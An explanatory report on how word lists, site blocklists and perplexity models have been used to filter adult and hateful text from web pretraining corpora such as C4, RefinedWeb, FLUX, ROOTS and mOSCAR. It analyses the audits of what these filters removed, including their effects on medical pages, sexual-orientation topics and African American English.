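A word that is ten times as frequent on adult pages as on other pages multiplies the odds that a page is adult by ten, and a word equally frequent on both has no effect. Words that are more frequent on other pages lower the odds, but none of the 2015 lists was written to lower them.

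In cross-validation on 217 adult and 4,351 other home pages, Behrendt's program missed 3.2% of the adult pages and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the others. The 2015 filter missed 2.1% and wrongly flagged 4.5%. If 2% of a crawl were adult, then at these error rates about 75% of the pages Behrendt's program flagged would be adult, compared with 31% for the 2015 filter.

Behrendt warns that the two tests used different data. He found his adult pages by searching for words such as "porno" and dropped pages of 500 bytes or less, so he probably excluded most of the sites with almost no text that caused trouble in 2015. *LLM-Based Website Classification for Targeted Web Measurements* (2025) describes using language models to identify adult websites. Earlier researchers had identified them by searching web addresses for words such as "porn" and "sex".

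### Counting adult pages in Common Crawl

Luccioni and Viviano (2021), in *What's in the Box?*, used a list of word sequences extracted from adult websites to find out how much sexual text a crawl contained. They took a random 1% of the files from Common Crawl's release for November and December 2020 and had 5,835,339 pages after filtering by language.

Of these pages, 2.36% (about 138,000) had at least one hit, 1.36% (about 79,000) had three or more, and 0.73% (about 43,000) had ten or more. Raising the threshold from one hit to ten therefore reduced the count by more than two-thirds. About 42% of the pages with any hit had only one or two. Presumably some of these were adult pages with little text, and others were news stories, health pages or novels that happened to contain a listed phrase. Luccioni and Viviano counted hits without adjusting for length, so a long page was more likely to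 reach each threshold.

Each of the three figures therefore combines the adult pages that the list caught with the other pages that it flagged by mistake. The study measured only this total, so the figures do not show what share of pages were adult. A flagged share of 2.36% would result if 2% of pages were adult and the list had 90% recall and 76% precision. It would also result from 1% adult pages with 90% recall and 38% precision, or from 4% adult pages with 50% recall and 85% precision.

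Someone would have had to label pages by hand to separate these possibilities. A few hundred flagged pages would have given a fair estimate of precision. Recall takes more work to estimate because adult pages are rare among the unflagged ones. If 0.5% of unflagged pages were adult, a reader would have to check a thousand to find about five. Luccioni and Viviano had no labelled sample, and they found no other available method for sexual text to compare with their list.

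The share of adult content also depends on the language and the date. *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) puts it at 25% of Chinese text in Common Crawl in 2021 and 69% in 2026, counting tokens of at least three characters rather than pages.

### The same rules applied to hate speech

Luccioni and Viviano also searched the sample for hate speech, using entries from the Hatebase database. They found at least one hit on 17.78% of all pages and at least three on 6.38%. About 64% of the pages with any hit had only one or two, compared with 42% for the sexual list. This suggests that more of the hate-speech entries have innocent uses, though the study did not test individual entries.

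Because such lists wrongly flag many pages, Luccioni and Viviano counted a page as hate speech only if it had at least three hits. They set no minimum for sexual content. Under the same three-hit rule, 1.36% of pages would count as sexual content.

For hate speech, the word list could be compared with other methods. A classifier called HateSonar flagged 4.02% of pages and another, DELIMIT, flagged 5.24%, so the word list's three-hit total looks reasonable. But a sample of flagged pages showed that the methods caught different content. The word list picked up racial slurs, while HateSonar also found debates about racial supremacy. Many of the pages DELIMIT flagged were pornographic and mentioned violence against particular ethnic groups.

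### Perplexity as a filter for adult text

Luccioni and Viviano then tested whether a common quality filter would have removed these pages. Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues (2019), in *CCNet*, had trained a small language model on Wikipedia to predict each token from the four before it. Perplexity measures how badly such a model predicts a text. If it gives the N tokens of a text the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

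perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

Two tokens with probabilities of 1/10 and 1/1,000 have a perplexity of 100, the same as if each had a probability of 1/100. Low perplexity means a text resembles Wikipedia. Wenzek and colleagues scored every page and divided the pages in each language into three equal groups by score. Journalism and other well-written text tended to land in the group with the lowest perplexity, while pages full of keywords got high perplexity. Some good text, such as chatty blog comments and specialist forums, also got high perplexity, so they decided not to delete pages by their score.

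Luccioni and Viviano divided their sample the same way. They reported figures for the whole sample and for the best and worst thirds, from which one can calculate the figures for the middle third.

| Hits on the page | Whole sample | "High quality" third | Middle third | "Low quality" third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual list, 1 or more | 2.36% | 1.81% | 1.30% | 3.97% |
| Sexual list, 3 or more | 1.36% | 0.42% | 0.55% | 3.11% |
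| Sexual list, 10 or more | 0.73% | 0.08% | 0.13% | 1.98% |
| Hate list, 1 or more | 17.78% | 18.95% | 17.20% | 17.19% |
| Hate list, 3 or more | 6.38% | 6.19% | 4.69% | 8.26% |
| Hate list, 10 or more | 1.16% | 1.17% | 0.61% | 1.70% |

Among pages with any sexual hit, half of those in the low-quality third had at least ten hits, compared with only about one in 23 in the high-quality third. Single hits on high-quality pages were therefore probably mostly incidental, and a rule that removed every page with a hit would have removed many of those pages by mistake.

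About 90% of the pages with ten or more sexual hits were in the low-quality third of the corpus. Deleting that third would remove most of these pages, but 96% of the deleted pages would contain no entry from the sexual list. The method would work even less well for hate speech, since only about half of the pages with ten or more hits were in that third.

Jansen, Tong and colleagues (2022), in *Perplexed by Quality*, reversed the method. They had first tried to find adult pages in OSCAR, a multilingual corpus made from Common Crawl, with ordinary classifiers. Two classifiers trained on tweets had F1 scores of 89% and 91% in testing, but flagged 75% and 79% of a gigabyte of OSCAR as adult. A third, trained on adult pages from OSCAR itself, still flagged 65%. Its harmless examples came from sources such as Wikipedia, emails and video subtitles, so it may have learned to recognise web pages in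 general.

They then trained a small language model on 23,702 adult pages, so low perplexity now meant a page resembled adult text. With a threshold of 13.51, this model had an F1 score of 99% in testing and flagged a more believable 1% of the gigabyte. But on a file that had supplied none of its training pages, it flagged only 4 of the 31 pages that already had an adult tag, along with 1,225 pages that had none.

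Jansen and colleagues regarded the 1,225 as newly discovered adult pages. Some may well have been, since the tags came from a list of addresses and were incomplete. But a perplexity of 13.51 means the model gave each token a probability of about 1 in 13.5 on average, which is very high for a model of this kind. The pages may mostly have been near-copies of its training pages. Jansen and colleagues themselves suggest the model had learned only the kinds of adult text found in the first 900 files. Ortiz Suarez and Abadji (2023), in *OSCAR 23.01 Release*, nevertheless announced that the next version of the corpus would include adult-content detection with such models.

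Kim, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking KenLM*, combined the two approaches to filter for quality. They argue that a model trained only on good text does not reliably give bad text a high perplexity, and their examples include a politely written advertisement for online roulette. They therefore added a second model trained on spam and tweets, and scored each page by

0.7 × z(good) − 0.3 × z(bad),

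where z is a page's perplexity under each model, measured in standard deviations from the average. Low scores are best. They kept the best 30% of pages and checked how many of the pages that another classifier had rated as educational were among them. A Wikipedia model alone kept 55%, a model trained on scientific papers and textbook-style text kept 71%, and the combination kept 82%. When they added collections of hate speech and profanity to the second model's training text, the figure fell to 79%. They suggest that those collections contain so much offensive language that they no longer resemble ordinary web pages.

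## The C4 corpus and the Shutterstock list of bad words

The list behind C4's filter came from Shutterstock, a company that licenses stock images. Programmers there compiled it to keep certain words out of the website's search autocomplete and recommendations, then published it under a licence that lets anyone reuse it. *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words* (2012) gives the question they asked of each word: "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" They add that the answer is subjective and varies between cultures, languages and places, so they had to make their best guess.

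They also invited outsiders to add words, particularly in languages other than English. The collection covers 27 languages, including Esperanto and Klingon. In 2021 the English list had 402 words and an emoji. Shutterstock has since stopped maintaining it, according to *LDNOOBW V2*, which merges it with many other profanity lists.

Shutterstock's question makes sense for a search box. Someone who wants pictures for an article on sex education can still type "sex" in full, so leaving the word out of the suggestions only makes them type a few more letters. Shutterstock had no reason to consider the separate question of whether a web page containing the word is obscene.

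### How the list came into C4

*Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2019) describes how a team at Google built a very large collection of English text from Common Crawl's April 2019 release. The team wanted it for comparing ways of training language models. They named it the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, and trained a family of models called T5 on it.

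Common Crawl was then producing about 20 terabytes of extracted text a month. Most of it was menus, error messages, duplicates and gibberish rather than natural language. The team wrote a few simple rules to clean it up.

| What the program found | What it dropped |
|---|---|
| A line without a full stop or other closing punctuation | The line |
| A line of fewer than three words | The line |
| The word "Javascript" | The line |
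| Fewer than five sentences on the page | The page |
| The placeholder text "lorem ipsum" | The page |
| A curly bracket, as a sign of program code | The page |
| Any word on the Shutterstock list | The page |
| Less than 99% probability that the page was English | The page |
| Three sentences in a row that had already occurred elsewhere | The repeated copy |

Raffel and colleagues justify the rules by saying that much of the crawl, including offensive language, placeholder text and source code, was unlikely to help with any of the tasks they planned to test. They do not explain why they chose this list or why a single match should be enough to remove a page. Their examples of earlier work that inspired the rules concern language detection, short lines and duplicates, so the word list may have been their own addition.

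The team handled the word "Javascript" differently. Many pages contained a warning to switch JavaScript on, and because the team could tell little about the rest of a page from that warning, they deleted only the line. If they had treated listed words the same way, a long article that used one in passing would have lost a sentence or a paragraph instead of being removed entirely.

### Did the filtering help?

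The team tested whether cleaning improved the models by training one on C4 and another on a version of the same crawl without the cleaning rules, then comparing the two on standard tests.

| Test | C4 | Unfiltered | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE (language understanding) | 83.28 | 81.46 | 1.82 |
| SuperGLUE (harder language understanding) | 71.36 | 68.04 | 3.32 |
| SQuAD (questions about a passage) | 80.88 | 78.78 | 2.10 |
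| CNN/Daily Mail (summarising news) | 19.24 | 19.14 | 0.10 |
| English to German | 26.98 | 26.55 | 0.43 |
| English to French | 39.82 | 39.34 | 0.48 |
| English to Romanian | 27.65 | 27.21 | 0.44 |

The model trained on C4 did better on every test than the one trained on the unfiltered version. But the unfiltered version dropped every rule except the check for English, so the comparison cannot show what the word list contributed. The list could have helped a little, made no difference, or done some harm that the other rules made up for.

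Measuring the effect of the word list requires a copy of C4 made with every other rule but not the list. Dodge, Sap and colleagues made such a copy in 2021 for *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*. Google had published the scripts for building C4 but not the corpus itself, and running the scripts cost thousands of dollars. Dodge's team built three versions of the corpus and put them online for download.

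| Version | Documents | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| English pages, no other filter | 1.1 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| All filters except the word list | 395 million | 198 billion |
| All filters (C4) | 365 million | 156 billion |

Together, the filters removed about 1,244 billion tokens, which is the difference between Google's two training sets. The word list removed the last 42 billion of these, or roughly 3%, and the other rules removed the rest.

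Google's test was also a poor way to detect any harm from discarding text. Each model trained on only about 34 billion tokens, at most around a fifth of C4, so neither ran out of text. And none of the seven tests was designed to measure knowledge of, say, sexual health. Raffel and colleagues found in the same study that the subject of the training text can matter a great deal. A model trained on Wikipedia and a collection of books scored 50.93 on a reading test called MultiRC, against 25.78 for the model trained on C4. They attribute this to the large share of fiction in both the test and the books. If a list removes much of the text on a subject, the loss would probably show up in a test on that subject.

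### Fewer pages but much more text

The last two rows of the table differ only by the word list. It removed 30 million of 395 million documents, or about 8%, and 42 billion of 198 billion tokens, or about 21%. The average length of a removed page was

42 billion / 30 million = 1,400 tokens,

while the pages that stayed averaged

156 billion / 365 million ≈ 430 tokens.

The published figures are rounded to the nearest million documents and billion tokens, so removed pages could have averaged anywhere from about 1,320 to 1,480 tokens. Even at the low end, they were on average more than three times as long as the other pages. The filter removed 8% of pages but more than twice that share of tokens. The share of tokens matters more for training, because a model learns from tokens.

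A one-hit rule is more likely to remove long pages, and that alone could produce a gap of this size. Suppose nine in ten pages had 280 tokens and one in ten had 2,480, for an average of 500, about the same as the corpus average before the word list was applied. If the chance of removal were proportional to length, about half of the removed pages would be long ones, and removed pages would average about 1,370 tokens. So the gap is not evidence that the removed pages were of any particular kind, and they could have been erotic novels, court judgments or long discussion threads.

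### What the removed pages were about

To find out, Dodge and colleagues took 100,000 of the removed pages at random and had a program sort them into 50 groups by vocabulary. It first gave each word on a page a weight, using a standard measure called TF-IDF:

weight = (frequency of the word on the page) × log(number of pages / number of pages with the word)

A word that occurs on every page gets a weight of zero, since log 1 = 0, while a word that is frequent on one page and rare elsewhere gets a high weight. After simplifying these lists of weights, the program grouped the pages using k-means clustering. It placed 50 points among the pages, assigned each page to the nearest point, and moved each point to the average position of its pages. It repeated these last two steps until the groups settled. The researchers then decided what each cluster was about from its most characteristic words.

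Sixteen of the 50 clusters were largely sexual, and they held 31% of the sampled pages. If the sample is representative, about 21 million of the 30 million removed pages belonged to the other clusters, whose topics included science, medicine, law, politics, religion, gaming and infant care.

With 100,000 pages, the random error in the 31% is only about 0.3 percentage points, but what the figure means is less certain. It isn't the filter's precision, for two reasons. The Google team wanted to remove offensive language in general, and some of the other clusters consisted of hate speech, so those removals were intended. And a cluster's theme is weak evidence about any single page in it. A thread in a gaming cluster may be full of slurs, and a cluster of largely sexual pages may include advice on contraception. Like Luccioni and Viviano, Dodge's team did not label a random sample of all the flagged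 pages by hand, so the precision remains unknown.

Still, hate speech and misplaced pages seem unlikely to fill most of the other 34 clusters, so the list probably removed millions of ordinary pages on subjects nobody meant to exclude.

### Darwin and sexual selection

A more recent experiment accidentally tested the rule on scientific vocabulary. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, studied tools that people use to resist AI companies. One kind, the crawler tarpit, traps a program that collects web pages in an endless maze of generated text. The team built a tarpit and ran its pages through reconstructions of several pipelines, including C4's, to see whether such text would get through the filters used for pretraining corpora.

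A Markov generator filled the pages with text, choosing each word according to what tends to follow the preceding words in a source text. The source was Charles Darwin's *The Descent of Man, and Selection in Relation to Sex* (1871). The generated text has Darwin's vocabulary but makes no sense.

C4's word list rejected about half of these pages because they discussed sexual selection, Darwin's theory of how competition for mates shapes a species. Only 49.2% of the pages passed the whole C4 pipeline, so the list must have caused nearly all of the rejections. Zhang and colleagues do not say which entry matched, but "sex" is on the list and is the obvious candidate.

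The pages were gibberish, so the corpus would have lost nothing of value. But the generator roughly preserves how often each word occurs, so real passages of similar length from Darwin's book would presumably face a similar risk of being removed. The figure of one half shouldn't be extended to biology as a whole, because few scientific books use the word as often.

C4's rules check for listed words, including one in Darwin's title, but not for grammar, so the pages that passed were as meaningless as those that failed. In another version, Zhang's team also deleted common words such as "the" and "and", and 49.2% of the pages still passed.

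### Pages that mention sexual orientation

Dodge and colleagues also asked whether pages that mention certain groups of people were more likely to be removed. They searched for 22 patterns covering gender, sexual orientation, race and religion, such as "lesbian", "Muslim" and "white". For each they computed the pointwise mutual information between the mention and removal:

PMI = log [P(mention and removal) / (P(mention) × P(removal))]

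The PMI is the logarithm of the ratio of the removal rate among pages with the mention to the overall removal rate, which was about 7.6%. If the filter removed 15.2% of the pages containing some word, the ratio would be 2, and the PMI would be 1 using base-2 logarithms. A removal rate of 30.4% would give a PMI of 2, and a word with no connection to removal would have a PMI of 0.

The five words for sexual orientation ("lesbian", "gay", "homosexual", "bisexual" and "heterosexual") scored highest, above words for racial and ethnic groups. That "heterosexual" also scored high suggests that the filter was catching pages about sexuality as well as pages about minorities.

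But a filter that removed only pornography would also give "lesbian" a high PMI, because the word is a common category on pornographic sites. To check whether the filter was removing other pages too, the team read a random sample of 50 removed pages. Among those mentioning "lesbian", 22% were not offensive or sexual, and among those mentioning "gay", 36% were not. Several of these were about same-sex marriage or dating.

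So most of the removed pages containing "lesbian" (78%) or "gay" (64%) were pages that the filter was meant to catch. The remaining 22% and 36% correspond to 11 and 18 pages out of 50, which suggests that the team read 50 pages for each word. If so, the 95% confidence intervals for the inoffensive share run from about 13% to 35% for "lesbian" and from about 24% to 50% for "gay". A sample this small is enough to show that a substantial minority of these removals were mistakes, but not much more.

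It also leaves out the share of all inoffensive pages about gay and lesbian life that the filter removed, which matters most to someone worried about how a model will handle the subject. Reading the removed pages isn't enough to calculate this share, because one also has to know how many such pages stayed. If 1 million inoffensive pages mentioned "gay" before filtering, losing 50,000 would be a minor problem and losing 500,000 a serious one, but the removed pages could look the same in both cases.

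### Whose English the list removed

The audit's most widely cited finding concerns dialect. The team estimated the variety of English on each page, because finding out who wrote 395 million web pages would be impractical and they considered it ethically questionable to guess. They used a statistical model that Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues had built in 2016 from 60 million tweets with known locations and US census data on race and ethnicity. It estimates how much a text's wording resembles African American English, Hispanic-aligned English, White-aligned English or a fourth "other" category. The team assigned each page to the category with the highest probability.

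| Variety of English | Share of pages removed by the list | Share of C4 after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| African American | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% | 0.09% |
| Other | 7.2% | about 2% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% | 97.8% |

A page classified as African American English was thus almost seven times as likely to be removed as one classified as White-aligned. One reason is that the list includes a slur that some Black speakers have reclaimed and use among themselves, often as a friendly word. The filter matches only spelling, so it removes pages containing the word regardless of who is speaking or to whom.

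Weighted by category size, the four rates imply that the list removed about 6.3% of all pages, while the document counts give 7.6%, probably because the two calculations cover slightly different sets of pages. This difference is far too small to explain a gap between 6% and 42%.

The dialect model is a more serious worry, because it was trained on tweets and the audit applied it to web pages. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works in *Data Caricatures*. Three native speakers of African American English, all trained in linguistics or computational linguistics, judged 1,054 texts from pages that the model had assigned to the dialect. Among other things, they judged whether each text contained recognisable features of the dialect.

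The model was often wrong. The speakers found such features in 44.7% of the texts it scored between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23.0% of those it scored above 0.9, though the share should have risen with the model's confidence. Many of the wrongly classified pages were lists of search terms or names of artists such as Lil Wayne. A rapper's name in a tweet may well be a sign of who is writing, but on a web page it may be there to attract people searching for music.

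These scores also do not cover most of the pages in question. Deas and colleagues counted 280,604 pages in C4 for which African American English was the most likely of the four categories, but only about 60,000 with scores of 0.5 or more. The model therefore gave the dialect a probability below one half for nearly four fifths of the pages assigned to it, and the published shares do not show how often those assignments were correct.

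This makes the 42% hard to interpret. Suppose that only 40% of the pages classified as African American English before filtering were actually in that dialect. If the list removed 30% of the misclassified pages, it must have removed 60% of the genuine ones to reach 42% overall. If it removed 60% of the misclassified pages, it removed only 15% of the genuine ones. A 15% removal rate would still be more than twice the rate for White-aligned English, but the disparity would be much smaller than the one reported in the audit.

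Other evidence from the same study makes the low figure less likely. Deas and colleagues repeated the count and found 447,032 documents in the version without the word list and 280,604 in C4, a removal rate of 37%, close to the original result. They used the same model, so the repeat confirms the arithmetic but doesn't test whether the model classified documents correctly. But they also used a second program that looks for 17 grammatical constructions, including a missing form of "to be", as in "he at home". Rappers' names and search terms would rarely trigger it. All 17 constructions were less frequent in C4 than in the version without the word list. The missing "to be" was the most common before filtering and much less common afterwards.

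Song lyrics are another possible explanation, since many rap lyrics contain words on the list. Before filtering, nearly 15% of the pages classified as African American English shared a run of eight tokens with known hip hop lyrics. After filtering, 12% did. Combined with the document counts, these shares imply that the list removed about half of the pages with lyrics and about 35% of the rest. Lyrics therefore raised the overall removal rate only slightly, though the collection of lyrics was incomplete, so some pages with lyrics will have been missed.

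Some of the text the list removed was also no loss to speakers of the dialect. Deas and colleagues asked the three speakers whether each text was suitable for a language model to imitate and whether it reinforced stereotypes. Unsuitable and stereotyped texts were more common in the version without the list, so the filter partly did what it was meant to do. However, the speakers' agreement was slight on suitability and no better than chance on stereotypes.

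The list very probably removed African American English at a much higher rate than White-aligned English. The size of the difference is less certain, because the original estimate depends on a classifier that was wrong more often than right on the pages people checked. The 32% removal rate for Hispanic-aligned English was measured with the same classifier, and Deas and colleagues did not test that category.

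### The advice against blocklists

Dodge and colleagues recommend that developers stop using blocklists to build corpora from the web. They argue that whether a word offends depends on who says it and in what setting, and that people can be hateful or lewd without using any listed word. They also argue that a model trained on a corpus filtered this way will work badly on text by and about the people whose pages are missing, which would make tools such as machine translation and search less useful to those people.

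The last point is a prediction, because the audit team measured what the filter removed but did not train models on C4 with and without the list. They did find one direct effect on T5. Before a model processes a text, a tokeniser splits it into pieces from a fixed vocabulary. The Google team built T5's vocabulary of 32,000 pieces from the filtered English corpus and some French, German and Romanian text. Since the filter had removed every English page with a listed word, those words did not get their own pieces. T5's tokeniser therefore splits "sex", a common English word, into "s" and "ex". This may not matter much in practice, since a model can learn the meaning of a word in two pieces, as it does for many rare words.

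One argument for the list is that its effects can be audited. Because the list was public and the rule was simple, Dodge's team could measure exactly what the list removed by switching off that one step and comparing the results. Other researchers can repeat the comparison or test a single entry.

Outsiders cannot inspect many of the alternatives to word lists. *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024) points out that developers who filter with classifiers have often used proprietary ones. DeepMind, for example, used Google's SafeSearch to filter the training data for its model Gopher. If SafeSearch removed pages about same-sex marriage, nobody outside Google could find out by reading a list. Classifiers can also be too lenient. In a comparison by Stranisci and Hardmeier, the classifier-based filters for harmful text removed less than 1% of sentences.

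The other argument for word lists is that they need little computation. In 2019, running a good classifier over a billion pages would have needed much more. This argument has weakened as computing has become cheaper, but it still applies because corpora have grown too.

C4's word list was public from the corpus's release in 2019, but the audit came two years later, after Google had trained T5 and a larger model called the Switch Transformer on the corpus. Anyone reading the list before then could have noticed that it included "sex", but it would have been hard to predict that 402 words would remove a fifth of the text.

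The audit is also stronger evidence against C4's particular filter than against word lists in general. Dodge and colleagues tested one list, compiled for a search box, with the strictest possible rule. The Google team could have deleted the entries that are ordinary words in medicine and law, or required several different entries before dropping a page. They could also have dropped only the matching line, as they did for "Javascript", though that would have kept most of the text on a pornographic page. Any of these changes would probably have kept many of the pages in the medical and legal clusters. None of them would have caught the innuendo and veiled insults that Dodge and colleagues also mention, because those contain no listed word.

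## Word lists in the pipelines of later models

Developers who built corpora after C4 kept using word lists, but many dropped C4's rule of removing any page that contains a listed word. The team behind the Falcon models looked for banned words only in web addresses. Several other teams still checked the page text but removed a page only if listed words made up too large a share of it, or if it contained two different listed words. A French team kept C4's rule unchanged for part of its corpus.

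### A site list made for schools

Several pipelines look up a page's address in the UT1 list before they check its words. The university Toulouse 1 Capitole publishes UT1, a collection of lists by theme, including adult content, gambling and blogs. Schools use it to control which websites pupils can open. According to *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus*, Fabrice Prigent updates it two or three times a week. People add some entries, and programs find others through search engines, existing indexes and addresses already on the list.

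Each theme has a list of whole domains and a list of single addresses. On social networks and other sites where users post the content, the address list lets a filter block a pornographic account without blocking everyone else's.

The adult list had about 3.7 million entries when the OSCAR project used it in 2022 to label pages in its corpus. The Falcon team used a later version for its corpus, RefinedWeb, and chose ten of UT1's themes, with about 4.57 million entries in total. Of these entries, 99% were adult sites, and most of the rest were phishing sites.

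*The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* describes a test of this list on 832 million pages. The list matched 6.04 million of them, or 0.73%. Matches per entry ranged from one page to 79,000, so the team inspected every entry with more than 4,000. There were at most about 1,500 such entries, since 1,500 entries with 4,000 matches each would account for nearly all the matched pages.

During the inspection, the team found popular blogging platforms and pop culture news sites and took them off the list. Fewer than 100 entries were wrong, but these sites had so many pages that they made up a significant part of what the list removed. If there were 50 such sites with 20,000 matching pages each, only about one entry in 90,000 would be wrong, but a million of the 6.04 million matches, or one in six, would be mistakes. Harmless sites with fewer matching pages would have escaped the inspection and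 stayed on the list.

Schools can find such errors more easily, because a teacher can complain if the school blocks a blogging platform by mistake. Nobody is likely to notice that the platform is missing from a training corpus.

### Scoring the words in an address

UT1 can only block sites that somebody has already found. To catch others, the Falcon team compared the words in each address with three lists of its own:

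- Entries such as "groupsex" and "xvideos" counted anywhere in the address, even inside a longer word, and one match was enough to remove the page.
- Entries such as "porn", "xxx" and "orgy" counted only as whole words, and again one match was enough.
- Entries such as "sex", "webcam" and "escort" removed a page only if at least two of them matched.

The team kept "ass" off the first list because it occurs in "Massachusetts". It required two matches from the third list so that one ambiguous word would not remove a medical or legal page. It compiled all three lists by hand, partly by looking at pages that a classifier called ToxicBERT had given unusually high toxicity scores.

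The team gives two reasons for ignoring the text of the page. Word lists such as C4's remove medical and legal pages, and classifiers can remove too much text from minorities. Checking web addresses also takes little compute, because a program can do it before extracting any text.

An address is also short, so it is less likely to contain a listed word by accident. If innocent matches occur once per 5,000 words, an eight-word address has about a 0.16% chance of containing one, compared with about 8% for a 400-word page. But the method depends on the site's owner choosing a revealing address. It cannot catch an erotic story on a site with a neutral name unless the site is already on the blocklist.

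### The same method in FLUX

FLUX looks up each site in UT1 before it applies its three word lists for addresses, which it calls strict, hard and soft. *FLUX* reports how much each check removed:

| Check | Rule | Pages removed | Tokens removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| UT1 | The site's domain is on the list | 12,057 | 16.8 million |
| Strict words | One match between hyphens or dots | 343 | 0.5 million |
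| Hard words | One match anywhere in the address | 2,545 | 3.7 million |
| Soft words | Two matches | 396 | 0.6 million |

The site list accounted for 79% of the pages removed because of their addresses, partly because it ran first.

FLUX and RefinedWeb give "strict" and "hard" opposite meanings. In RefinedWeb, strict entries match inside longer words and hard entries match only whole words. A developer who copied RefinedWeb's hard list into FLUX's hard check would match "orgy" anywhere in an address and block pages about *Porgy and Bess*.

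RefinedWeb's developers chose certain themes from UT1 and removed the mistakes they found, whereas FLUX rejects a site that appears under any theme. One of UT1's themes is blogs, so this rule could remove ordinary blogs if FLUX's developers loaded the whole collection. They say the check is meant to remove adult sites, so they may have loaded only part of the collection. They do not mention checking the list for harmless sites.

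FLUX looks up only a site's registered domain, such as "example.com", so an exact lookup would miss UT1's entries for single accounts or pages on a larger site.

The share of tokens that the UT1 stage removed is uncertain. *FLUX* gives it as 0.26%, but the 16.8 million tokens removed are only 0.004% of its starting corpus of 424.9 billion. The 0.26% would be correct for a corpus of about 6.4 billion tokens. The other percentages for the address checks imply a similar total, while those for later stages fit the full 424.9 billion.

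The developers most likely counted the address checks on a sample about one sixty-sixth the size of the full input. In that case 0.26% is the right share, and the page counts in the table do not cover all 10,000 archive files named in the paper. RefinedWeb's results support this explanation. The removals and the final corpus in FLUX add up to about 235 million pages, of which 12,057 would be 0.005%, less than a hundredth of the 0.73% that matched the Falcon team's version of the same list.

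### Removing C4's word list from the pipeline

FLUX's developers also tested C4's one-hit rule as part of their pipeline. They built four versions of the corpus from the same crawl and trained a small model (530 million parameters) on 10.6 billion tokens from each. Each model's score is its average result on nine tests of knowledge and reasoning.

| Version | Tokens left after removing duplicates | Score |
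|---|---|---|
| Address and language checks only | 42.4 billion | 41.76 |
| With page-level quality filters and C4's word list | 23.4 billion | 44.24 |
| With a further quality filter and removal of single lines | 21.0 billion | 44.68 |
| Without C4's word list, but with six more rules for removing lines | 27.2 billion | 45.45 |

The last version differs from the third in that it drops the word list and adds more rules for removing lines, so the test cannot show how much of the higher score came from dropping the list. The added rules can only make the corpus smaller, so the extra 6.2 billion tokens must have come from dropping the list. They make up 23% of the final corpus, close to the 21% of tokens that the list removed in C4, although the two pipelines used different filters and crawls made six years apart.

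FLUX's developers suggest that rules for single lines can now deal with the same unwanted text, but none of the eleven kinds of line that FLUX removes has anything to do with sexual or abusive words. The rules target text such as cookie notices, menus, dates and lines written mostly in capitals. FLUX looks for sexual words only in web addresses.

### Lists written by speakers of each language

A developer can also keep checking the text but use a better list and a less strict rule. BigScience, a year-long project with over a thousand researchers, did this for ROOTS, the corpus it used to train BLOOM, a large multilingual model. People chose the sources for 62% of ROOTS. The rest came from an earlier version of OSCAR, and BigScience applied the word lists to this part.

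In *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus*, Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues (2023) describe using word lists to remove pornographic spam, which is common in crawls in many languages. They asked contributors to write a list in their own language, avoiding general words about sexuality and favouring precision, so that a page with listed words would very probably be spam. By this standard, "sex" should not be on the English list, although it is on the Shutterstock list.

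The filter removed a page if listed words made up too large a share of its text, so it kept long articles with only a few listed words. Native speakers set the threshold for each language using a tool that showed its effect on real pages. *BLOOM* (2022) likewise describes fluent speakers choosing the word lists and the thresholds.

This method depends on finding native speakers to supply settings for each language. ROOTS covers 46 human languages, but BigScience took text from OSCAR only in the 13 that had such settings, including Arabic, Basque, English, Hindi and Vietnamese.

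The word list was one of six kinds of filter. Together, the filters removed 17.2% of pages in English, 5.2% in Basque (the lowest share) and 48.8% in Bengali (the highest), but these totals do not show how much the word lists contributed. Another filter removed pages with too few function words, such as "the" and "of". It was meant to catch pages stuffed with search terms, and would presumably also catch some pornographic spam that contained no listed word.

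Laurençon and colleagues found that, after filtering, English text from OSCAR still tended to have a higher share of listed words than text from the sources people had chosen. Some difference was expected, since the filter keeps pages just below its threshold. The comparison does not show whether those pages were spam or ordinary pages that used a listed word.

*IndicLLMSuite* (2024) describes a similar rule for text in Indian languages, which removes documents with a high proportion of sexual or otherwise unsuitable words. Its developers also published their word list, so others can check or correct it.

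### Requiring two different words

The multilingual corpus mOSCAR combines text and images from web pages in 163 languages. *mOSCAR* (Futeral, Zebaze and colleagues, 2024) describes two word filters with different rules. The first looks for adult content with an English search pattern similar to one used by the university behind UT1, and removes a document after a single match anywhere in its text.

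This filter removed 0.5% of documents on average. It used an English pattern and most of the documents it removed were in English, so it did little about adult text in the other languages. Futeral and colleagues acknowledge that it probably also removed harmless text, such as text from communities that use explicit words in a non-sexual way. They accepted this because they valued recall over precision, the opposite of BigScience's choice.

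The second filter uses a separate list of "toxic" words for each language. It removes a document only if the document contains at least two different entries, because some entries, such as "breast" in English, have innocent uses. The filter therefore keeps an article on breast cancer screening that repeats "breast", unless the article also contains another listed word.

The share of documents removed varied with the amount of text in the language:

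| Documents in the language | Share removed |
|---|---|
| More than 5 million | 0.95% |
| 500,000 to 5 million | 2.13% |
| 50,000 to 500,000 | 0.47% |
| Fewer than 50,000 | 0.64% |

These differences could come from the lists, the languages or the websites in the corpus. A low figure could mean that a language had little toxic text or that its list missed most of it.

Unlike Google's team, Futeral and colleagues read a sample of what they had removed. They took 1,000 random documents in each of their native languages, English and French, and found 568 with toxic content. They do not make clear whether 568 is the total for both languages, which would put the filter's precision at about 28%, or the number per thousand, which would put it at about 57%. Either way, a large share of the removed documents were not toxic, even with the two-word rule.

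Low precision matters less when a filter removes so little. At a removal rate of 0.95%, the filter would wrongly remove between 0.4% and 0.7% of all documents. C4's list removed about 8% of documents, so it would have needed a precision above 90% to wrongly remove as small a share of its corpus. The comparison does not cover recall, because Futeral and colleagues did not report checking a sample of the text they kept for toxic documents.

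### Lucie and the return of C4's rule

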